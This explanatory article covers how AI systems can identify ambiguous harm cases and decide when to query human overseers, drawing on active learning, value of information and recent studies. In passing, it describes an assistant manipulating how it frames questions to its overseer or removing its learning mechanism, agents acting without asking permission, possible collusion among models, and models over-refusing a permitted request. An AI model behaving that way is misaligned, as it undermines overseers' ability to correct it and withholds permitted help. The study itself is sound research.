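# Resolving Ambiguous Cases of Harm by Asking Humans

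## What an ambiguous harm case is and why an AI would ask

Developers can teach an AI system what counts as harm by training it on acts that people have already judged harmful or harmless. The system looks for a rule that fits those judgements. Usually several rules fit, and eventually a new case is harmful under some of them and harmless under others. One remedy is for the system to ask a person. The subject draws on machine learning, where researchers have long studied which examples a learner should ask about, and on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to act as people intend.

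In an invented example, an AI care assistant on a hospital ward has learned to recognise harm from acts its developers labelled. Three features matter: the person ends up worse off (w), someone withholds information from them (i), and they did not consent (c). Every act the developers labelled harmful had all three features, and every act they labelled harmless had none.

These labels don't settle which rule defines harm. A *candidate definition* consists of one or more of the three features, and an act is harmful under it when all of those features are present. There are seven such definitions, and all of them fit every label, so the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. It then encounters two new cases.

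In case A, a patient has agreed in advance that staff should hold back any bad news until after her surgery. Bad news comes, and the delay means she will miss a chance to say goodbye. Staff have withheld information from her and she ends up worse off, but she consented. In case B, a fully informed and consenting patient follows a regimen that leaves her worse off.

| Features the definition requires | Case A (w and i) | Case B (w only) |
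|---|---|---|
| w | harm | harm |
| i | harm | no harm |
| c | no harm | no harm |
| w and i | harm | no harm |
| w and c | no harm | no harm |
| i and c | no harm | no harm |
| w, i and c | no harm | no harm |

Case A is harm under three of the seven definitions, and case B is harm under one. A case like this, harmful under some candidate definitions and harmless under others, is an *ambiguous case*. No facts are in doubt, so the assistant couldn't resolve it by rereading the consent form or watching the patient all night. It needs a decision about what the word "harm" covers. Ambiguous cases are not rare, at least in this example. Three features make eight possible combinations, and the labels settle only two of them, leaving the other six ambiguous.

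The *overseer* is the person or panel whose judgement the assistant asks for, and a *query* is a question to the overseer about a case, a comparison or a rule. Suppose the assistant asks about case A. The answer "harm" rules out the four definitions that require a lack of consent, while "no harm" leaves only those four. The answer therefore settles whether an act can harm someone who agreed to it, and "no harm" would also settle case B without another query. Machine learning researchers call the set of definitions still consistent with the answers the *version space*.

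An assistant that is unsure which definition of harm applies can act on the one it considers most likely, refrain from anything that might be harm, or ask. Refraining is not clearly the safe choice, because in case A it means telling the patient her bad news before surgery, which she had asked the staff not to do.

### Where the idea came from

A common illustration is the story of a neural network trained on photographs to detect tanks hidden in a forest. It does very well, but only because all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the empty ones on cloudy days, so it has learned to detect the weather. Some versions swap the weather, and the story is best taken as a fable, but there are real cases like it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was in fact detecting chest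 drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It was useless for finding patients who had not yet been treated.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an undated entry on a site that explains AI alignment, uses the tanks to separate two similar problems, working out which concept the user meant and finding the exact boundary of a concept already chosen. A person who saw those photographs might notice that they fit several ideas and ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" A system that had already settled on brightness might instead show the user random patches of pixels at intermediate light levels, and the baffled user would label them all "not tanks". The system would end up with a very precise boundary for the wrong concept. The care assistant could make the same mistake. If it had settled on w alone, it might ask whether a bruise or a bad night's sleep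 counts as harm and never find out that consent was the point at issue.

The problem got its name at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* listed "ambiguity identification" as the technical problem of finding which dimensions a training set neglects, given that training set and a model of the world. It suggested generating queries that resemble earlier training data but differ along the neglected dimension, which is roughly how cases A and B relate to the labelled acts. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), called the problem *inductive ambiguity identification* and defined it as the search for robust techniques that detect such ambiguity automatically, "querying the user only when necessary".

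Much of the difficulty lies in the last two words of that definition. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they don't flag ambiguous inputs by default. Methods that keep a set of hypotheses and ask when they conflict do flag such inputs, but their guarantees mostly assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or future cases drawn from the same source as the training cases. Some also assume that one of the hypotheses is right. The care assistant meets this condition because the example specifies the three features. If harm also depended on whether the damage was reversible, all seven definitions could agree about a case and be wrong, and the assistant would not ask.

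A reader commenting on the Arbital entry raised a fair objection to the whole approach. A moderately sophisticated system could predict what the human would say about an odd case, so perhaps spotting the ambiguity is easy and the open question is whether the system is motivated to care about the answer. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, and what a user wants, cannot rely on that knowledge at every earlier step. The objection is probably stronger now that language models have learned from so much writing about how people judge such cases. But a predicted answer is still extrapolated from old examples, so it deserves the least trust in cases that least resemble them.

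Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to the company Aligned AI, approached the problem by looking at concepts. People once defined death as the heart stopping. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI trained on that definition that arrests heart transplant surgeons. The old definition worked while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, but medicine has since separated them. They call it *model splintering* when features that used to occur together separate and the label no longer fits well. *Concept extrapolation* repairs this by extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. In these terms, the care assistant's concept of harm splinters at case A, where w and i occur without c.

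A system can use unlabelled data to find out which rival definitions are worth telling apart, without anyone supplying a list. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong describes a toy task of sorting images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would work equally well for sorting the images. The unlabelled data narrows down the useful candidates. If the system starts to see a zero above a one, it needs one candidate based on the top digit and another based on the bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it needs different candidates. The system can do this before anyone labels the new images, but it has to encounter the new kind of case first.

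A small experiment comes close to comparing the assistant's three options. CoinRun is a simple platform game, and in the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" fitted the rewards equally well. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, then placed the coin at random. An ordinarily trained agent kept heading right and got the coin in 59% of levels, barely more than the 55.5% achieved by a fixed routine of moving and jumping rightwards. Their algorithm, which is proprietary, used unlabelled play from the new levels to produce both candidate goals. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65% of levels. This rose to 72% when a human had chosen between two images, one typical of success under each goal.

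One bit of human judgement therefore worked better than either the default goal or the cautious mixture. This is encouraging, but the human's choice was easy. The algorithm had already narrowed the possible goals to two, the two images showed the difference clearly, and the name CoinRun made the designers' intention obvious.

### Asking during training and asking before an action

A system can ask at two different times. One is during training, when its queries help clarify the concept of harm. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner chooses unlabelled examples for an "oracle", such as a human annotator, to label. Settles (2009) explains in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it may choose the data it learns from.

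The care assistant's developers might ask a panel of nurses about case A as a hypothetical, months before the system is used on a ward. Robotics has current versions of this. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people demonstrating a task often under-emphasise some feature of it because the task is tiring or physically awkward, which leaves the robot's learned goal ambiguous about that feature. Their robot asks targeted questions to resolve the ambiguity.

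Much of the theory assumes that no patient is waiting while the nurses decide, and that a bad guess by a half-trained system hurts nobody. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) note in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* that much of the active learning literature tries to reach an accurate classifier with few labels and ignores the errors the learner makes along the way.

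Just before an action, those errors are the only concern. In case A, the patient is on the ward and the surgery is this afternoon. Réveillard and colleagues study a model of this situation. Cases arrive one at a time, and for each the agent can either guess or accept a penalty to get the correct label from an expert. A correct guess earns the highest reward available, and a wrong one is penalized at least as much as the call would have been. The agent gets no feedback after a guess, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The expert's labels are stored for later cases, so a query before an action can also serve as a training query. A training query is a weaker substitute for a query before an action, because answers to last year's hypotheticals may not cover the current patient.

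*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, points out that the same slight doubt can be acceptable before a reversible action and unacceptable before an irreversible one. A missed farewell, for example, is about as irreversible as a harm can be short of death or injury. The survey also points out that an agent that asks whenever its confidence dips has lost its autonomy. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes work that trains agents to seek help from work that adds a run-time policy to decide whether the agent should pause. Some of these policies set a threshold on the agent's confidence, and others calculate whether the benefit of a clarifying question outweighs its drawbacks.

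Current agents do not reliably stop to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about everyday tasks such as deleting files, editing calendars and making purchases. In each one, a model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models first judged proposed actions, then carried out the tasks in 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tool-using runs with a question to the user.

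The cause of the drop is not yet clear, because the two settings differ in several ways at once. For example, the tool-using models never saw the proposed action, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Nearly all of the scenarios are also about whether the user has authorised something benign, not about harm. But three of the models followed written rules about when to ask with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the models seem to have trouble with the cases that no rule settles. This is a bad sign for a care assistant, which could pass a test in which its developers show it case A and ask whether it would check with someone, and then fail to ask anyone when the case comes up on the ward.

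### What makes asking difficult

Overseers have limited time. The three-feature example has seven definitions and six ambiguous combinations; with ten features of the same kind there would be 1,023 definitions and 1,022 ambiguous combinations. A well-chosen question can settle many of these at once. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that has learned from examples of happy people and spends its first week asking the operators about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation. The programmers lose interest before it asks whether the human-shaped things need to have brains. To the system, all three were simply dimensions without training data. It needs to rank its questions by how sharply the candidate definitions disagree about a case and by how much the answer would change what it does.

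The overseer may also not know the answer. The expert in the model of Réveillard and colleagues always has the correct label, but real overseers of harm cases often won't. In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein warned of questions that the operators cannot answer. Armstrong thinks, as he says in the AXRP interview, that some concepts have one obvious successor when they splinter and others have several. "Temperature" split into a quantity in physics and a feeling on the skin, and the old word could reasonably refer to either. Harm may be like that in case A, where thoughtful nurses could disagree. People often disagree even on mundane matters. The three annotators whom Pochampally recruited were unanimous on 79 of the 156 scenarios.

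The system that asks may also have a stake in the answer. Arbital notes in passing that all the standard worries about user queries apply here too. Soares describes one of them, in which a system rates some outcome highly and predicts that further training data would lower that rating. Judged by its current ratings, the new data would make things worse, so the system might act to remove the mechanism through which it learns from people. Less drastically, it might influence what the overseer says. If the care assistant scores well when the ward runs smoothly, it has a reason to prefer that case A count as harmless, and it also writes the query. It could ask whether staff should respect a patient's clearly stated wishes before surgery, or whether they should let her miss her last chance to say goodbye. Both descriptions of case A are accurate, but an overseer could easily say yes to the first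 question and no to the second.

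## Finding the cases on which rival definitions of harm disagree

With three features, a person can write out the table and see where the seven definitions conflict. The table for ten features would have more than a thousand rows, too many to read. The assistant needs to find the contested cases without going through every definition. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky described the standard method in *Query by Committee* in 1992. It uses a small sample of definitions to represent the whole version space.

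### Query by committee

The method repeats five steps:

1. Draw several definitions at random from the version space. These are the *committee*.
2. Let each member classify the available cases as harm or no harm.
3. Ask the overseer about the case on which the vote is closest to even.
4. Discard every definition that the answer contradicts.
5. Draw a new committee from the survivors and start again.

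If the surviving definitions are equally likely and a fraction p of them classify a case as harmful, the overseer will answer "harm" with probability p, leaving a fraction p of the definitions, or "no harm" with probability 1 − p, leaving the rest. On average, a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of them survive. This is smallest when p is one half, because either answer then eliminates half of the definitions. A case on which nearly all the definitions agree could eliminate nearly all of them, but only if the overseer gives the answer that hardly any of them predict.

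The expected gain from a query, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and an even split gives exactly one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. Case A, the patient who asked not to hear bad news before surgery, is harm under three definitions of seven and scores 0.99 bits. Case B, the regimen that leaves a consenting patient worse off, is harm under one and scores 0.59. An answer about A leaves 3.6 definitions on average, and an answer about B leaves 5.3, so the assistant should ask about A.

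If the overseer calls A harm, the remaining definitions are w, i, and the pair w and i. The assistant can then ask about case B. An answer of "harm" leaves only w, while "no harm" leaves two definitions, which a third question can separate. If the overseer says A is not harm, four definitions remain, all of which require a lack of consent. A good next case is a fully informed patient whom staff treat against her will and who ends up worse off, because this is harm under two of the four definitions. One of the seven definitions takes two questions to identify, and each of the other six takes three. The average is 2.86 questions, the lowest possible with yes-or-no questions.

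With ten features, the best question is about a case that has nine of them. Such a case is harm under the 511 of 1,023 definitions that don't require the missing feature. Ten such questions, one for each missing feature, settle the definition. A case with only five of the features is harm under 31 definitions, and asking about it gains 0.2 bits. An assistant that chose its hypotheticals carelessly could take up a lot of the nurses' time and learn very little.

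Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a version with a committee of two. Cases arrive in a stream. For each one, the learner draws two surviving definitions at random and asks about the case only if they disagree. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of surviving definitions that count the case as harm. The assistant would ask about case A 49% of the time it came up and about case B 24% of the time, without counting votes. It stops once the two draws have agreed on enough cases in a row. If it tolerates a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of missing that target, then after three queries it needs a run of about 700 cases. This is reasonable when cases are much easier to get than answers.

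Asking about cases on which rival definitions disagree can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose harm depended on a single number, such as how long staff delay bad news, and the assistant had to find the cut-off. If all delays are equally common and every cut-off is equally likely, a question about the middle of the uncertain range always halves that range, and nine answers bring the error rate below 0.1%. If the assistant picks delays at random, most of its questions soon fall outside the uncertain range, and the same accuracy takes about 665 answers. Halving the error again would take one more well-chosen question or about 665 more random ones. Choosing questions well therefore makes the number of answers needed grow with log(1/error) instead of 1/error.

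Freund and colleagues proved that this rate holds if the possible definitions are not too complex and each query yields at least some fixed amount of information on average. They showed that the second condition holds for perceptrons, simple classifiers that use the sign of a weighted sum of features. In a closely related problem, they found that a committee of two gains more than 0.67 bits per query, however many features there are. The proof also assumes that the overseer never errs, that the true definition is among the candidates, and that future cases come from the same source as the stream. The first assumption might be acceptable for a hospital, but the last is harder to accept for harm, because much of the worry is about cases unlike any seen so far.

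A high gain per query is also not enough to guarantee a low error rate. If harm depends on two separate cut-offs, one for delays in passing on news and one for doses of a sedative, the assistant could ask only about delays and gain a full bit from each answer, halving the number of surviving definitions. It would still know nothing about doses, so its error rate would never fall below a certain level. Freund and colleagues used an abstract version of this example to argue for drawing the questions from a natural stream of cases. In such a stream, the committee rarely disagrees about delays once their cut-off is nearly settled, so the assistant starts asking about doses.

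Real cases also have the advantage of making sense, which invented ones may not. Freund and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters by letting the algorithm construct its own queries, many of the images contained no recognisable character for a person to label. Similarly, an assistant that freely combined features of harm could ask about a patient who gave informed consent while unconscious. But useful real cases become rarer as the assistant learns. Seung and colleagues noted that the time needed to find a disagreement is inversely proportional to the remaining error.

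### Asking whenever one definition dissents

A more cautious rule is to ask unless all the surviving definitions agree. This is *disagreement-based* active learning, which grew out of work by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, whom Freund and colleagues credit with the idea of filtering a stream of cases. Under this rule the assistant always asks about case B, although it counts as harm under only one definition in seven. If the true definition is among the survivors, any verdict they all share is guaranteed to be correct, while a majority verdict is not.

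The number of questions this takes depends on how widely the surviving definitions disagree. For the set of definitions that differ from the true one on at most a fraction r of cases, D(r) is the share of cases on which at least one of them differs from it. The *disagreement coefficient* is the largest value of D(r)/r. The number of questions needed is roughly this coefficient, times the complexity of the full set of definitions, times log(1/error). For a single cut-off the coefficient is 2, because cut-offs within r of the true one can only disagree with it about cases within r on either side.

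The coefficient can also be as large as the number of cases. Suppose the candidates include a sensible rule and, for every possible case, a copy of that rule with the verdict reversed for that case alone. Under one copy, for example, harm requires w, i and c, except for the patient in bed 12 on 3 March. With N equally common cases, each copy differs from the sensible rule on only 1/N of them, but every case has a copy that differs on it, so the coefficient is N. If the sensible rule is the true one, each answer eliminates exactly one false rival, and the assistant has to ask about every case to eliminate them all.

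This happens when developers try to be safe by admitting any computer program as a possible definition. They could treat rules with arbitrary exceptions as unlikely from the start because such rules take longer to write down. This may not be enough, because those rules would still be possible, and some real exceptions in ethics also look arbitrary at first. The set of definitions has to be broad enough to include the right one and regular enough for questions to narrow it down. Developers choose this set before the first query, and much of the method's apparent power comes from that choice.

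### Telling disagreement from noise

The usual score for a split vote is *vote entropy*. If n_y of the K committee members give the answer y, it is

vote entropy = −Σ_y (n_y/K) log₂(n_y/K)

If every definition gives a yes or no and the committee is the whole version space, this equals H(p), so cases A and B still score 0.99 and 0.59 bits.

Trained models usually give probabilities, so a split vote can reflect very little disagreement. Suppose a line in the ward log reads only "patient upset after visit". Half the models in the committee put the chance that a nurse would call this harm at 51%, and the other half put it at 49%. Counted as votes, this is an even split and scores a full bit, even though every model gives the nurse about an even chance of calling it harm.

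A better score subtracts the uncertainty that each member already expects. If member k gives probability p_k to the answer "harm", the score is

H(average of the p_k) − average of the H(p_k)

This score equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of definition, or how much the learner would find out from the answer about which definition is right. Researchers often call it BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (Steck and Jaakkola, 2002) derives the same quantity as a measure of how far the members' predictions diverge. The line in the ward log now scores less than a thousandth of a bit. If half the members had predicted 95% and the other half 5%, it would score 0.71 bits, because either answer would be strong evidence against half the committee.

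The score filters out noise only if the members have learned that the case is noisy. Overconfident members might also give probabilities as far apart as 95% and 5% on the ward log, and the assistant would then ask a question nobody can answer. Nurses may split evenly over case A because they hold different moral views. If the committee has learned to predict this split, every member would give a probability near 50%, and the score would fall to almost zero. By this measure, the assistant has nothing more to learn about case A, but the hospital still has to decide what its staff should do. Answers that vary between nurses or from one day to the next need separate treatment.

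### Where committees come from

In the care example, the committee can be the whole version space. Nobody can list the version space of a neural network, so researchers approximate a sample from it. The most common way is to use an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately from different random starting points or on different random resamples of the data. Training many large networks takes a lot of computation. A method called *dropout* takes less, because it randomly switches off parts of a single network each time it makes a prediction, though researchers dispute how well this represents the network's real uncertainty.

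A third option is to keep a probability distribution over the network's parameters and draw committee members from it. This is difficult because a network can have billions of parameters, so *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) restricts the distribution to a small set of directions in which the parameters can vary. The method updates the distribution after each answer with a Kalman filter, a tool engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, and can draw as many committee members as needed. On simulated control tasks, it used labels at least as efficiently as four established alternatives and ran much faster.

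Small committees can miss minority views. If ten members are drawn at random from the care assistant's seven definitions, there is a 21% chance that none of them is w and they all agree that case B is harmless. A view held by one surviving definition in a hundred would be missing from the committee 90% of the time. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) notes that the method cuts the version space exactly in half only in the limit of an infinitely large committee. Steck and Jaakkola found that when a query's answer bears on many things at once, the committee needs at least 2^L members for the mutual-information score to add up properly over L independent uncertainties, or 1,024 members for ten uncertainties. They replaced the score with a measure that compares members in pairs and works with a committee of two, but it no longer measures information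 gain.

A developer can use language models that others have already trained as the committee, giving several of them the same case and seeing where they disagree. These models aren't samples from a version space, so they may not all agree with the labels collected so far. But they were trained on a great deal of what people write about harm, and they can process a case described in ordinary words without anyone first reducing it to features.

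### A committee of twelve language models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea, looking for unclear rules in the documents that AI companies write to govern their models' behaviour. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write user requests that brought the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with the good of the business. For each request, the models also wrote two variants in which the user leaned towards one of the values. After refusals and incomplete outputs were removed, more than 410,000 scenarios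 remained.

Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For every scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed each response on it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the disagreement score. If three models score 1 and two score 5, for example, the standard deviation is about 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios chosen for variety, most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

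The researchers then checked whether disagreement between models indicated problems in the rules. They gave OpenAI's detailed published specification to three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), along with the responses of the five OpenAI models. Each judge labeled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers used the majority label. All five models' responses were judged non-compliant in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

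When five models respond to a request in five different ways, at least one response should comply with a clear and consistent rule. If none does, the rule may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found examples consistent with this. In one, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so any response to a request with both legitimate and dangerous uses violated one of the two principles.

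The judges often disagreed with one another. Any two of them agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one scenario, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted a curriculum that left both out because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because omitting well-established theories made it unreliable. Their disagreement could help someone revise the specification, because it shows that the judges differed on whether a rule about factual accuracy covers omissions.

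Disagreement seems to be a good way to find places where rules deserve a second look, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules are at fault in any particular case. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, about nine scenarios in ten had at least one response that passed. The 9.7% figure also depends heavily on how strict the judging is, and rises to 49.4% if a response counts as failed whenever any one judge objected. Because an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure, part of the link between disagreement and failure may only mean that scenarios that are hard for the five models are also hard for the three models judging them.

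The models sometimes disagreed even when all their responses were acceptable. When asked how to make weapons for self-defence from household items, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every response. If an assistant queried its overseer about every such disagreement, it would be asking about helpfulness or style rather than harm.

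The study has two larger gaps as a source of evidence about harm. No human overseer answered any of the contested scenarios, so it can't show that asking would have resolved them. The models that wrote the scenarios also often refused to produce dangerous ones, so the collection contains few real biological and chemical risks and probably covers the highest-stakes cases worst.

### When the committee agrees and is wrong

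A committee's votes do not reveal a mistake that all its members share. Zhang and colleagues found such a case among the scenarios with low disagreement. A user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and all five OpenAI models refused. The judges found that this violated the specification, which told models to present views from any point of an opinion spectrum and gave a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company. It is reasonable to think that the models were right and the specification was wrong. Either way, the vote did not reveal the conflict that a human needed to settle.

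Models from one company share training data, methods and reviewers, so their errors are likely to coincide. Models with aims of their own might even agree on purpose. Adding models from other companies makes the committee more independent, but it also makes its disagreements harder to interpret, because those companies want different things from their models. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this. In samples of 1,000 scenarios, all five OpenAI models failed in 5.1% of those on which they disagreed with one another, but in only 3.6% of those on which the twelve models disagreed.

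The other way to fail is for no member to hold the right concept, a possibility that approaches to active learning commonly assume away, as Steck and Jaakkola note. Good questions can then make things worse. Suppose again that reversibility matters, and that the ward's overseer means by harm leaving someone irreversibly worse off. The care assistant, which has no such feature, asks three sensible questions:

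| Case | Overseer's answer | Surviving definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A: the patient misses a last goodbye | harm | w; i; w and i |
| B: a chosen regimen leaves the patient tired for a week | no harm | i; w and i |
| Staff keep a surprise party from a patient | no harm | w and i |

The answers are honest and consistent, and they leave only the definition of harm as being worse off and uninformed. A fully informed and consenting patient is then about to lose the use of a leg in a procedure she doesn't need. The overseer would call this harm, but it is harmless under the one remaining definition. The assistant has no rival definition left to disagree with that result, so it doesn't ask. Before the first question, the case would have counted as harm under at least one of the seven definitions, w alone.

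An assistant can sometimes notice that the right definition of harm is missing from its candidates. If the overseer later says that a temporary harm to an uninformed patient doesn't count, no candidate fits all the answers. This empty version space means that either an answer was wrong or the right definition was never a candidate. But the assistant needs that answer first, and it has no reason to ask for it when the remaining definitions all agree on the case.

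The obvious precaution is to ask the overseer about some randomly chosen cases even when the committee agrees, but this is a slow way to find mistakes. At the 0.7% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, an overseer would have to check about 140 low-disagreement scenarios to find one in which all five models failed. A broader set of definitions would also help, unless it is so broad that it includes rules with arbitrary exceptions, in which case no question can split the set.

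### When choosing questions beats picking them at random

The theory predicts that far fewer questions are needed than with random selection, but two experiments from 2026 on training language models with preferences had opposite results. In both, each query is a choice of the better of two responses to a prompt.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions. During training, each model produced fresh responses, and an AI judge compared pairs of them. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses to those prompts that differed most in implicit reward, a measure of how much training had raised a response's probability. This did no better than picking pairs at random, and each cycle took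 about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any sample of its own responses is informative enough.

Active selection did help where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random selection sometimes badly damaged its performance. Its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the average score barely changed.

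Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, found a clear advantage in choosing which pairs of responses to have people compare. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of it, using human preference labels from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method estimates the gap in quality between the responses in each pair and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then selects the pair for which the uncertainty exceeds the gap by the most, because a wide margin of error doesn't matter if the better response is clear anyway. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods.

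They also calculated how many labels this can save in principle. In their example, 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1, and one is nearly tied, with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about 10,000 labels to get every comparison right, while theirs needs about 200. Like most of the theory, the calculation assumes that the true preferences fit the kind of model being trained.

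Some active methods do worse than choosing pairs at random. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 nearly tied ones, Zhao and Jun tested *uncertainty sampling*, which always asks about the pair that currently looks closest to a tie. It kept returning to the 40 hard pairs, which all depended on much the same hidden factor, and left many of the easy pairs unsettled. It came last by a wide margin.

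These results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested one active method, and its last step favours pairs in which the model already finds a large difference. This is nearly the opposite of looking for contested cases, and the method did not use a committee. They also measured success by how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of its untrained version, averaged over ordinary prompts. Random questions do well by that standard because they cover ordinary prompts in proportion to how often they occur. Ambiguous cases of harm may be rare. If one ward case in a thousand resembles case A, an assistant that picks its questions at random will need about a thousand questions, on average, to reach one whose answer shows whether consent matters.

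## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An even split between the candidate definitions doesn't mean that the assistant should ask. If it would refrain from an act whatever the overseer said, the answer would teach it something about harm but change nothing on the ward. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Ronald Howard, in a 1966 paper, developed a measure that depends on what a decision-maker would do differently. This is the *value of information*: the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. Subtracting the cost of asking gives the net value of a question q:

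net value(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)] − cost(q)

Here y is a possible answer, a is a possible action, and U(a) measures how good the outcome of that action is. The first term is the value of the best action given each answer, averaged according to how likely each answer is. The second term is the value of the best action without asking. The assistant calculates the net value of every question it could ask. If the highest is above zero, it asks that question and then repeats the calculation. Otherwise it acts on what it already believes.

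Leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't have negative expected value, because the assistant could always ignore it and do what it was going to do anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this. The expected value of any fixed action, averaged over the possible answers, equals its expected value now, and choosing the best action for each answer can't do worse than choosing one action for all of them. It follows that an assistant that would do the same thing after every answer gains nothing by asking. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows, so it doesn't apply if, for example, a patient goes into surgery before the answer arrives.

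### Cases A and B again

Suppose an act gains 2 if harmless and loses 10 if harmful, while refraining is worth 0. The seven definitions are equally likely, and the overseer always answers truthfully.

In case A, where staff would hold back the bad news, acting has an expected value of (4/7 × 2) − (3/7 × 10), or about −3.14, so without asking the assistant would refrain and get 0. If it asks first, it has a 4/7 chance of hearing "no harm" and acting for a gain of 2, so asking adds 8/7. In case B, the regimen that leaves a consenting patient worse off, acting has an expected value of (6/7 × 2) − (1/7 × 10), or about 0.29, so without asking the assistant would act. If it asks first, it acts only when the regimen is harmless, which raises the expected value to 12/7, an increase of 10/7.

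| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Best decision now | refrain (0) | act (0.29) |
| Expected value after an answer | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| Value of information | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Disagreement | 0.99 bits | 0.59 bits |

Case A ranks first by disagreement, but case B ranks first by value of information. In case A, the assistant already avoids the worst outcome by refraining, so an answer can at most allow it to perform a harmless act. In case B, the assistant is about to go ahead with a one-in-seven chance of losing 10, and an answer would remove that risk.

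More generally, if p is the chance of harm, the value of an answer is the smaller of 10p, the expected loss that a question would prevent, and 2(1 − p), the expected gain that refraining would give up. An answer is worth the most, 1.67, when the two are equal. This happens when p is 1/6, where the assistant is indifferent between acting and refraining. At an even split, an answer is worth only 1. The more lopsided the stakes, the further the most valuable question is from an even split. If the harm were a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the most valuable question would be about a case with a 0.2% chance of being harmful. For very severe harms, the best questions can therefore be about cases that are harmless under nearly every candidate definition, which a vote count would rank near the bottom.

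Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, for an agent whose only reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. Ranking questions by disagreement therefore suits an assistant whose job is to identify the definition of harm, but this one has to decide what happens to patients. Even methods meant to improve decisions often use information gain instead of the value of information. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) presents a method for a fixed total budget that picks the step with the most expected improvement per unit of cost. When the step is a question about preferences, the method uses the fall in uncertainty as a proxy for that improvement. If the questions about A and B had equal costs, such a rule would ask about A first.

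### What an answer is worth for later cases

Case B comes first only if the assistant applies each answer just to the case it asked about. Suppose the ward has one patient of each kind today, and the assistant may ask one question. If it asks about A and the answer is "no harm", that also settles B, so it can go ahead in both cases. If the answer is "harm", B is harmful under one of the three remaining definitions, and the assistant should now refrain in B too. The answer about A is therefore worth an extra 0.86 in case B, for a total of 2.

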